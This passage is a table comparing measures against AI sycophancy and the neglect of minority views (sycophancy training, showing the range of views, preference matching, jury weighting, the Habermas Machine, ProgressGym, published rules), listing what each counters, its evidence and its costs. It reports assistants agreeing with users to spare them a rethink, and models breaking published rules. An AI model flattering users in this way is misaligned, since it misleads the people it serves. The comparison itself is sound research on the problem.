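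The cheapest measures act on a single answer, and the better-tested ones for minorities need a group of people willing to spend time on each other:

| Measure | What it counters | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training against sycophancy | Agreement that spares people a rethink | Reduces it in developers' tests, less so for subtle forms | Users miss the agreement, and reformers may get the majority's answer |
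| Adding the absent person's view | Objections that users no longer hear | Not tested alone | Guesses about people the assistant hasn't heard |
| Showing the range of views | Minority answers dropping out | Models scored 0.35–0.41 out of 1 | Longer answers, and someone defines "reasonable" |
| Preference matching | Majority tuning | 29–41% closer to raters' preferences on small models | Each user hears one view by chance |
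| Worst-off group, or a chosen jury | Majority tuning | Over 33% better for minority groups; juries changed 14% of decisions | Tiny groups can get too much weight, and raters must give personal data |
| Devil's advocate | Conformity in groups | Some help in using AI advice; sincere dissent worked better in people | Easy to dismiss, and dangerous if disguised |
| Habermas Machine | Minorities ignored in group decisions | Preferred to human mediators 56% to 44%; minority weight rose from 0.29 to 0.36 | Time, and opinions move toward the majority more often than away |
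| ProgressGym | Assistants that fall behind | No clear gain from forecasting over following | Treats later values as better |
| Published rules | Agreement, dependence and hidden slant | Models break them often enough for outsiders to measure | The company writes the rules |
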